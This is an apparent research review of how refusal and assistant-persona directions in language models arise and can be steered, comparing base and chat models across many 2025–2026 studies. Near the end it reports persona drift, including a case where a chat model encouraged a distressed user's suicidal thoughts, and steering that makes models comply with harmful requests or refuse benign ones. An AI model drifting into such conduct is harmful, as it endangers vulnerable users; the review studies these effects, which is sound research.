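The technical report for Qwen2, the generation after Qwen 1.5, says that the developers used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text, and mixed in instruction data. They may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, but this isn't public. Gemma 2's developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Filtering could make a base model refuse more often even if it adds no refusals to the data. If it removes passages where someone asks for something harmful and gets it, a larger share of the remaining harmful requests are followed by a refusal.

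Part of this dispute is about what "base model" means. A model that learns to predict synthetic conversations is still learning to predict the next token, so in that sense it remains a base model. But the experiment is meant to show what a network learns from ordinary text, so the source of the training text matters.

The older models give clearer evidence. LLaMA 1's refusals can't come from ChatGPT transcripts, and Llama-2-7B, whose September 2022 cutoff predates ChatGPT's release, reportedly refuses some harmful requests too. One of the researchers also tested Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on a public dataset called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the prompt included Vicuna's introduction, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

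The Pythia result is a useful baseline for steering. A two-sentence description of an assistant raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100% without a steering vector, although the researcher gave no figure for harmless requests. The result also fits a simple account of why base models refuse. The prompt names an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text sometimes turn down improper requests. A prompt that named a villain's henchman would probably get fewer refusals. Refusals in which the model claims not to know how to help fit the same account, since people on the web often say this.

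In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) looked for a refusal direction at successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public. Labunets found no direction that worked in the base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning. This is the opposite of what the Qwen and Gemma results would suggest, though it may not hold for larger models.

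*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested directly whether pretraining data affects a base model's safety by adding reflections on safety to the data. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on the standard base model, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% on two versions trained with the reflections. A developer can therefore make a base model considerably safer by changing only its pretraining data.

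The training data also affects which words set off a behavior. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, and "chicken" at the start of an answer became a cue for careful reasoning. They did not run the same intervention for refusal, but they found similar cues for it. Starting the base model's answer with "I'm sorry" made it more likely to refuse both harmful and benign requests. Starting it with "Okay," reduced refusals and led to more harmful answers. Adding a period and a blank line before "Okay" made the refusals more selective, closer to those of the post-trained versions.

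The newer base models therefore can't show that refusal comes from ordinary web text. LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that some refusal comes from it, but Pythia refuses less often, and both models' refusals are cruder. The fluent refusals of Qwen and Gemma may well be partly due to chatbot text, filtering or both.

### How many directions refusal needs

Research since Arditi and colleagues' paper supports the claim that adding a single direction is enough to cause refusal, and that many different directions have this effect. The paper's title suggests the stronger claim that each model has only one such direction.

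Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how much steering with two, three or five directions at once improves on steering with one in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction did nearly as well as five in the two chat models they used, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

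They got a different result for what they call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. Even five directions did not give reliable control by their full criterion, which requires more than inducing refusal. Some kinds of refusal may therefore be harder to steer than safety refusals.

Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information, and of questions that treat the model as a person. Some pairs were almost parallel, such as hate speech and help with crimes (cosine similarity 0.92), while others were close to perpendicular, such as incomplete requests and wrongly refused benign requests (−0.06). Yet in Gemma, adding any of the 11 at high strength made the model refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of benign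 ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusals. The direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the one for questions about the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

Their explanation is that the directions share a core of internal features and add others specific to a topic or style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly splits refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety into a direction common to both and a remainder specific to each. In its control experiment, random vectors did not account for the increase in refusals, so disturbing the network isn't enough to explain the effect.

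Developers can also train a model to have several refusal directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters trained this way. In each model, four to six directions could each bring compliance with benign requests below 80%, and two or three of them could each bring it below 10%.

If a direction from the chat model makes the base model refuse, that doesn't necessarily mean both models use that direction for refusal. If many directions lead to the same response, the base model might normally use a different one and still respond to the chat model's. LLaMA 1 may be such a case, since both vectors raised its refusal rate but produced different kinds of refusal.

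Labunets offers a reason why so few dimensions are enough: training examples of refusals tend to begin with the same words. Suppose that the correct first token of a refusal is t. At the last layer, a training step then favors a change in the activation proportional to

w_t − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the output embedding of token k and p_k is the probability that the model currently gives it. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", each example contributes the same w_t, and the changes mostly line up.

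The stable rank estimates how many directions carry a substantial share of a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals one divided by the frequency of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 4 if four first tokens are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, the activation changes also tended to have higher stable ranks when the openings were more varied. However, the changes predicted from the first tokens only partly matched the actual refusal direction, so the opening words are probably not the whole explanation.

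### How the vector produces a refusal

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of refusal vectors through three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, they also compared the mean-difference vector with two vectors trained by gradient descent. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. This helps explain how several directions can all cause refusal, because the later layers convert them into much the same signal.

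Cheng and colleagues then tested two parts of attention separately. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a position reads from, and attention values determine what it copies from them. With the mean-difference vector added, the three models refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests. When they held the scores at what they would have been without steering, the models still refused 86% to 97%. When they did the same with the values, the refusal rate fell to between 1% and 51%.

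So the vector does little to change which tokens the model attends to. It mostly changes what the model copies from them, and part of that change points in the same direction for every input. When the researchers converted this part into tokens, one attention head in Gemma produced words meaning "forbidden" for all three vectors. This fits the indiscriminate refusals, since much of what the vector adds is the same content about prohibition, whether the user has asked about poison or yoga. The experiments did not include base models, so it's unknown whether the vector works the same way in them.

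Steering at a single token may be enough to trigger a refusal. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for the chat model Llama 3 8B and added it at only the first token of the response, at a higher strength than usual. When asked why the sky is blue, the model refused to answer. The activations at the following tokens also fell in the region typical of refusals, although the researchers had stopped steering. They describe this region as a basin, meaning that later layers draw nearby activations together and so correct small disturbances. A large enough disturbance moves the activation into a different basin. Their evidence for refusal is a single illustrated case in one chat model.

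The persistence also has a simpler explanation. A model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own output, so after "I'm sorry" the likely continuation is the rest of a refusal. Wang, Dravid and colleagues got the Olmo-3-7B base model to refuse more by supplying those words, without changing its activations. A refusal vector might therefore do little more than select the opening, after which the base model completes a familiar kind of text. Scoring responses by their opening phrases can't distinguish this from a deeper change. Refusal would then be an easy case for a constant vector, since the model needs steering only briefly, whereas an instruction to write three paragraphs without using a certain word has to affect the whole answer.

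### Base-model features that chat training reuses

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that chat training produces selective refusal by changing when existing features activate rather than by building new ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and used it to analyze both the base and chat versions.

For each version, they picked the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and added each combination to the chat model on harmless requests. The combination from the chat model's list caused refusal about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the one from the base model's list.

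All of these features came from the base model, so the features needed for refusal existed before post-training. But most of the features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model were not among those that responded most in the base model. This suggests that chat training connects the recognition of harm to features that can produce a refusal. A steering vector bypasses this connection by activating such features directly on every input. Reuse of base model features may not fully explain refusal, however, because other methods find refusal features that seem specific to the chat model, and the chat model's list of features only roughly approximated the refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.51).

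The weak effect of the base model's list is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which directions computed in base models worked as well as those from chat models. Galichin and colleagues' experiment differed in using a smaller Gemma, approximating the direction with a few features, and steering the chat model. The difference in prompts may matter most. Galichin and colleagues gave the base model an instruction followed by a line break, while the earlier experiment marked the next turn as the assistant's. With no assistant in the prompt, a base model can still represent that a request is harmful, but it is much less likely to predict a refusal. A direction computed from such prompts could therefore represent mostly harm.

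## Making base models follow instructions with directions from the chat model

Instructions that apply to a whole answer should be harder to reproduce than refusal. Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors for many such instructions in chat models and added some of these vectors to base models. They use "instruction" to mean a constraint that could accompany almost any request, such as a format or a length, and not the request itself.

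### One vector for each instruction

The instructions come from IFEval, a public test of constraints that a program can check. Stolfo and colleagues used three types: output format (JSON, capital letters, no commas, a particular language), length, and words to include or avoid. For each format instruction, they subtracted the mean activation without the instruction from the mean activation with it, then scaled the resulting contrast direction to length 1 to get u.

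On a new request, they add cu to each activation h, where

c = z̄ − h·u

and z̄ is the average of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. Because u has length 1, the component after steering is h·u + c, which equals z̄. An activation that is already at this level doesn't change, and one that is above it moves back down.

The four chat models were Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. With the format instruction removed from the prompt, they satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, for example by writing a sentence that needed no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, they satisfied it between 60% and 90% of the time.

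An averaged vector can't convey some instructions. For example, one type of instruction tells the model to end with a particular sentence, but the sentence differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector averaged over all of them can't specify any one. Vectors for avoiding a word often made that word more likely. The researchers got better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

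The base models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and each prompt put the request between the labels "Q:" and "A:". Adding the chat models' format vectors improved accuracy whether or not the prompt included the instruction. A conciseness vector from the 9B chat model shortened the base model's answers, and more so at higher strength. The paper shows these results only in charts and rates answer quality only for the chat models, so the quality of the steered base models' answers is hard to judge.

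In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's vectors worked better than the base model's own, whereas in the refusal experiment the two did equally well. Stolfo and colleagues suggest a possible reason when they discuss the limits of their method: a vector may be less effective if the model wasn't following the instruction when they recorded its activations. Base models fail to follow instructions more often, so their vectors may represent the topic of the instruction more than any tendency to follow it.

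### Vectors built from attention heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used a more selective method in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Each attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and each add an output to the residual stream. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few heads that matter for a task. Earlier researchers had built function vectors from worked examples, but Davidson and colleagues built them from written instructions.

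The first step is to run the model on prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:", keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. The second is to replace the instruction with uninformative text, such as a fragment of Wikipedia, and set one head's output to its average from the first step. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

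score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

The researchers summed the average outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores. They added the resulting vector a third of the way through the network while the model processed a prompt containing only "Q: Egypt A:". The 50 tasks were simple, such as giving a word's opposite or its Spanish translation. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, and generally worked better in chat models than in base models.

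The researchers then added each chat model's vectors to its base version. Accuracy rose substantially in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B, nearly matching that of the chat models steered with the same vectors. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

Although the chat model's vectors failed in Llama-3.2, the 3B base model responded well to instruction vectors computed from its own activations, so post-training may have moved the representation to a different direction. The Llama-3.1-8B base model, by contrast, responded to the chat model's vectors but hardly at all to its own. The choice of layer partly explains this, because its own vectors worked better when added later in the network.

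OLMo-2 has public versions from each stage of post-training, so comparing them can show when instruction vectors become effective. With each version's own vectors, accuracy rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training with DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little.

The OLMo-2 base model could already mostly follow these instructions. With the best written instruction for each task, it scored 86%, and the fine-tuned and DPO versions both scored 87%. The first two stages therefore mainly changed how well the output of 20 heads could replace the written instruction. In the Llama models that the study examined most closely, the heads that mattered only for instructions were also in earlier layers after post-training than before.

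### Present but not connected

A base model can represent something without using it in the way a chat model does. Call a direction v *present* if the component of the activation along v reliably differs between inputs that have some property and inputs that don't. Call it *connected* if adding v changes the output accordingly. For a small α, adding αv changes the scores of the next tokens by about

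αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If the later layers ignore v, then Jv is close to zero, however clearly v distinguishes the inputs. J also depends on the prompt, so a direction may be connected in one context and not in another. Backtracking in reasoning models looks like an example, since a direction computed from a base model's activations causes it in a reasoning model but not in the base model.

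Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, argues that explaining by analogy is another example. Xu compared seven base models with their chat versions, using prompts about 600 concepts, such as how bar codes work. For each model, Xu took the mean activation on prompts asking for an analogy and subtracted the mean on prompts asking for a technical explanation. Xu then added the resulting vector while the model answered the technical prompts.

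A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency, and whether it addressed the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply. The steered scores below are the best across all layers on 100 development prompts, while the unsteered scores come from 300 test prompts.

| Model | Base, steered | Chat, steered | Chat, unsteered |
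|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 3.22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.98 |

Xu concludes that the direction exists in every base model but that its effect depends on how much instruction data the model saw in pretraining. Steering produced usable answers from the Qwen-2.5 base models, whose pretraining included such data, but mostly noise from the Gemma-2 base models, which according to the study saw none.

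This may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Xu gives no scores for the unsteered base models. Unsteered chat models score about 3 for ordinary technical explanations, and only one of the Qwen base models reached that level with steering. The Qwen base models might therefore score well because they answer questions, with or without the vector.

The Gemma scores have the opposite problem. The base models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question, whatever the steering. Even with perfect marks for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean could not exceed

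3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) ≈ 2.4

which is below every chat model in the table. A Gemma base model could have started writing excellent analogies about the wrong subject and still looked unresponsive. Xu acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate a disconnected direction from a general failure to follow instructions.

A better test is how much the vector changes the model's next-token probabilities, which Xu measured with the KL divergence (zero means no change). The divergence was at most 0.018 at any layer of the Gemma-2-9B base model, compared with 0.094 at the chat model's best layer. This suggests a weaker connection in the base model. But the divergence was only 0.004 in the Qwen-2.5-32B chat model, where Xu takes the low value as a sign that the model already uses the direction. Xu also describes the divergence in Gemma's base models as high in the discussion, which contradicts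 the results.

Even the claim that the direction is present needs more support, because subtracting one average from another always gives some vector. Each model also received only its own vector. Even at the most similar pair of layers, the cosine similarity between Gemma's base and chat vectors was only 0.37 to 0.66, depending on model size. So the chat model's vector might have worked where the base model's failed, as it did for format instructions in Gemma 2 2B.

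### Choosing a tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about which tool a request needs. To call a tool, a model writes the name of a program, such as a weather lookup, for other software to run. For each tool, the researchers averaged the last-layer activations on a few requests that needed it. They then predicted the right tool for each request left out of these averages by finding the average most similar to that request's activations.

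This method identified the right tool for 61% to 82% of requests in a public benchmark when applied to four base models: Llama 3.1 8B and the 1B, 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. The same models wrote the right tool's name for 2% to 10% of requests. The chat versions that the researchers tested wrote it for at least 90%.

The readout shows that the topic of the request is present in the base models' activations, but perhaps not that the models have chosen a tool and failed to name it. A small text encoder given only the request, not the list of tools, got 81%. A question about rain resembles other questions about the weather, and an activation can reflect that resemblance even if the model hasn't chosen a tool.

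Unfamiliarity with the answer format doesn't explain Gemma's failure. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the tool call, the Gemma 3 4B base model's score fell from 2.0% to 1.3%, while the Qwen 3 4B base model's score rose from 58% to 80%.

Wu and colleagues also steered models from one tool to another, by adding the difference between the two tools' averages at the last layer. On a list of 15 simple tools, they counted how often the model wrote the full name of the new one:

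| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% |

So the directions are connected to the output in these base models, though less strongly than in the chat models. Without steering, the Gemma 3 4B base model picked the right tool for 10 of the 15 requests on this list, though it had scored 3% on the benchmark. Whether a base model looks disconnected evidently depends a lot on the test.

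Evidence from simpler tasks supports the same conclusion. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed function vectors from worked examples for 12 tasks in three base models and their chat versions. To check whether the right answer was readable, Nadaf applied each model's output matrix to its activations at earlier layers. The answer was readable but steering ineffective in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model, all in Mistral models. Steering worked in 10 combinations where the answer wasn't readable at any layer.

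The Gemma-2-9B base model seemed unresponsive in Xu's experiment, but with steering here, it correctly named the category a thing belongs to about 90% of the time and almost always formed plurals correctly. However, these answers are a single word, and prompts such as "The opposite of hot is" already make the task clear. Explaining a concept by analogy requires the model to answer the question at length first. Gemma's base models may have failed at that, regardless of the analogy vector's effect.

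### Obeying one instruction or any instruction

Each instruction or task vector in these experiments represents something the experimenter chose in advance. When the prompt leaves the instruction out, the base model doesn't read it. If the model then writes in lowercase, this shows that it can write in lowercase and that the vector has roughly the same meaning in it as in the chat model, but not that it can read an unfamiliar instruction and work out what to do.

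Stolfo and colleagues also steered the base models while the instruction was in the prompt, which is closer to ordinary use. But the vector always matched the instruction, so the improvement could have come entirely from the vector, without the base model getting any better at using the written instruction.

To restore the general ability to follow instructions, a single vector would have to make the base model obey whatever instruction the prompt contains. One could test this by averaging the vectors for all instructions except one, adding the average to the base model's activations, and checking whether the model follows the remaining instruction when it appears in the prompt. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues report such a test.

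Averaging the vectors for different instructions might not work very well. In Phi-3, the vectors for avoiding commas, writing in lowercase and using JSON formed distinct clusters, so an average would lose much of what makes each one effective. It would keep only what they share, perhaps something like "there is a constraint to satisfy". Vectors trained on varied conversations are more promising, since they have to work for many different requests at once.

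What the per-instruction vectors restore is therefore the effect of particular instructions, and only part of it.

### What prompting recovers

A written instruction is a better test of the general ability, because the model has to read it. Davidson and colleagues measured how well base models did on their 50 tasks with no instruction, with ten worked examples, and with the best written instruction for each task:

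| Model | Base, no instruction | Base, ten examples | Base, best instruction | Chat, best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 66% | 63% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 82% | 82% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17% | 73% | 86% | 87% |

A written instruction closes between 77% and 98% of the gap between the base score (first column) and the chat score (last column), without any change to the activations. Base models can evidently follow simple instructions, provided the prompt makes clear that an answer comes next.

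These figures somewhat overstate how well prompting works. Another model wrote hundreds of candidate instructions, and the table uses the best one for each model and task. When averaged over the five best instructions, the base models' scores were between 55% and 82%. The tasks are also far easier than most of what people ask chat models to do.

Prompting also beats steering in chat models. When Xu asked the Gemma-2-9B chat model for an analogy, it scored 4.54, compared with 3.94 for steering. A vector's main advantage is that researchers can use it to test which direction at which layer is enough to change the behavior.

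Since GPT-3 in 2020, people have commonly gotten base models to do a task by showing them examples of it. Examples of a single task are limited in the same way as a function vector, because someone has to choose the task beforehand. The early setup with fourteen example conversations was more general, because it showed the model an assistant handling a variety of requests.

Recent studies still find base models unreliable without examples. For this reason, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave its base models three worked examples, while the chat models needed none. In one test, which required a list of 20 items whose frequencies match a given distribution, the base model received only one example. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), its error was at most 0.10 on three of five tasks and below 0.20 on all five.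 The chat model's error was at most 0.10 on all five.

In mathematics, worked examples can close the gap between large base models and their chat versions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models eight worked solutions before testing them on school-level word problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of the problems, and the chat version 91.5%. But this measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, and users usually want the first answer to be right. Small base models also did worse than their instruction-tuned versions on a harder test. A 3B Llama model solved 29.0% of those problems before instruction tuning and 67.2% after.

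Giving a base model more examples doesn't always close the gap with the chat model. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave both base and chat models 32 examples of how to classify text that might be promoting something illegal. The examples were chosen for their similarity to the text being classified, but the chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen still did better than the base versions. The study attributes this partly to chat models being better at producing a label in the required form, so some of the gap may have little to do with how well the base models understood the text.

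## Steering base models towards the assistant persona

The vectors for output formats and tool choices each restored one behavior that the experimenter had picked beforehand. A vector for the assistant's whole character might restore many at once. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If they are right, steering a base model towards that character might make it helpful, polite and careful.

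In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found an activation direction associated with the assistant persona in chat models and added it to two base models. The base models then described themselves more often as people in helping professions. The experiment didn't give the models any tasks, so it is unknown whether they also became better assistants.

### Building the Assistant Axis

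Lu and colleagues worked with the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to play it. They paired each prompt with each of 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 responses per role.

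A judge model sorted the responses into three groups: fully in the role, partly in the role (the model still called itself an AI), and not in the role at all. The researchers discarded the third group and averaged the activations over all the response tokens, usually at the middle layer, to get a role vector. Many roles had two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play.

For the default assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is

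a = (mean activation on default responses) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

This is a contrast direction, computed entirely from the chat model.

Steering along the axis clearly changes how chat models behave. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast them as a villain. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time.

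### Persona space

Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the 377 to 463 role vectors from each model to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. They call the space these directions span "persona space". It has few dimensions, with 4 components explaining 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other, and the roles are ordered similarly in all three models. The default assistant is only 3% of the full range from the end, while on each of the next nine components it is in the middle. The first component points in roughly the same direction as the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the default assistant wasn't at either end of the first component,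 so the researchers recommend computing the axis by subtraction.

Persona space is low-dimensional partly because each role vector is an average over many answers, which removes most of what the individual answers were about. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of persona space explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. A model's persona therefore leaves most of this variation undetermined, and a steered base model has to supply the rest itself. These percentages don't measure how much of post-training's effect lies in persona space, because variance excludes any shift that all responses share.

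### What the subtraction cancels

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses share. In both sets, a chat model answers a question inside a chat template, so there is little reason to expect the axis to make a base model answer questions or end its turns. It might even make the base model less likely to follow system prompts, because the role-playing responses follow an instruction to play a part, and steering chat models towards the Assistant makes them less likely to follow such instructions.

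Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give some evidence that the canceled part matters. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the chat version of Gemma-3-4B in three settings: answering as itself, playing one of four roles, and writing a story. They filtered out features that didn't distinguish the settings, then counted the remaining features that were strongly active in more than one setting. The default assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles at the three layers studied, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. They conclude that a chat model playing a role keeps a core of assistant features that story characters lack.

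A base model writing in the first person is probably closer to the story setting than to role-playing. To turn it into an assistant, a steering vector might have to supply the core of the assistant persona, which the Assistant Axis largely leaves out. Averaging activations over story characters instead of role-playing responses might give a more useful vector.

### Persona directions before post-training

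Lu and colleagues then looked for persona space in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They recorded its activations while it read the chat version's responses, then repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first component. They conclude that these directions probably come from pretraining.

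They also report that each role's vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears if, as seems likely, they measured it before subtracting the average role. If every role vector were the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a perpendicular, role-specific vector of length 1, even two unrelated roles would have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. The similarity between the components is better evidence because the analysis subtracts the average first.

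But the base model was only given these responses as input. It could represent the difference between a pirate's prose and a consultant's without being any more likely to write like a consultant. The directions are present in the base model but may not be connected to its output.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this problem by using text that base models wrote. They gave checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B descriptions of a character, such as "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and took the mean activation on text showing a trait minus the mean on text showing its opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Steering with vectors for "evil" raised the trait's score in base-model text by 4 to 26 points out of 100, depending on the kind of text. Vectors from base checkpoints also steered the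 finished chat model, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". This goes further than their results, which cover only four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The results show that a chat model keeps directions for characters it rarely plays. The Assistant could be a mixture of such directions, as the researchers suggest, but they didn't try to build the Assistant that way.

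### Steering the base models

To test whether the axis affects what a base model writes, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. They gave the base models five sentence openings to complete. Three were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two were about traits ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). For each opening and steering strength, they generated 400 completions, which a judge model sorted into categories.

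Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist, a consultant or someone else in a supportive or professional role. In both models, far fewer completions gave the speaker a religious or spiritual purpose. More completions described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

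So a direction from the chat model has a related meaning in the base model and affects its output. This is better evidence than the similarity between the components, but it is still limited because the researchers compared the axis with only one other vector, the first principal component. In Gemma, that vector increased professional purposes more than the axis did and reduced mental health ones, while in Llama its effects were ambiguous. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have shown how much the categories shift under any disturbance.

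The openings also elicit only self-description. A completion such as "My job is to help families through grief" may describe someone kind and helpful, but the model has no user to help. The experiment included no requests, harmful or harmless, so it doesn't measure the gap recovered for instruction following or refusal. A direct test would put a request between plain role labels, add the axis, and score the answer. The improvement might be small, since the subtraction cancels so much of what chat models do.

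### Where the AI identity comes from

The steered base models' completions described human helpers, not AI systems. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

The experiment is a weak test of this. The judge had ten categories for purpose, including coaching, religion, medicine and family roles, but none for AI or software. A completion about being a language model would have gone under "other" or perhaps under creative and technical work. AI speakers were probably rare, since the researchers chose the categories after looking at short summaries of the completions. But they would be rare anyway after "My job is to", since most text with that phrase is written by humans about themselves.

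Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, provides better evidence for the inference. Šekrst put questions about consciousness and inner life to OLMo 2 1B at successive stages of training, in five framings, and counted how often the text referred to its own speaker as an AI:

| Stage | With chat template | Without chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not used | 1.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.1% | 7.1% |
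| After DPO | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Final chat model | 33.8% | 5.2% |

The jump came with supervised fine-tuning. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a dataset that closely matches the pretraining data.

The base model could already write as an AI, though. It did so 765 times across its pretraining checkpoints, 74% of them when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Post-training seems to have made an existing character the default speaker, at least in this small model.

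Without the template, even the final chat model seldom called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues' openings also had no template, so a base model could have taken on much of the assistant's character without mentioning that it was an AI. Vectors trained on example conversations allow a fairer test, because researchers can ask the model who it is mid-conversation.

### How firmly post-training holds the persona

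Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model into the Assistant's region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their evidence is persona drift, in which a chat model moves away from the Assistant during a conversation.

They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and measured how far each reply's activations lay along the axis. The three chat models mostly stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

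*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation in LLaMA-2-70B. That work attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to the system prompt that sets its persona. This can't explain Lu and colleagues' results, because they gave their models no system prompt.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Part of the 53% to 77% may reflect the difference between therapy and coding conversations. The movement was also reversible. After a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, a series of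 ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

Coding may not protect the persona as well as these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) paused a long real coding session at various points and asked 23 models personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best. It rated the answers from 0 to 3 on how much they sounded like the usual assistant, and 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared early and didn't grow steadily. The two studies are compatible, since Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, and Ding and colleagues changed the subject before measuring. The lapses also differ in severity, since naming a favorite language is much less serious than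 encouraging self-harm.

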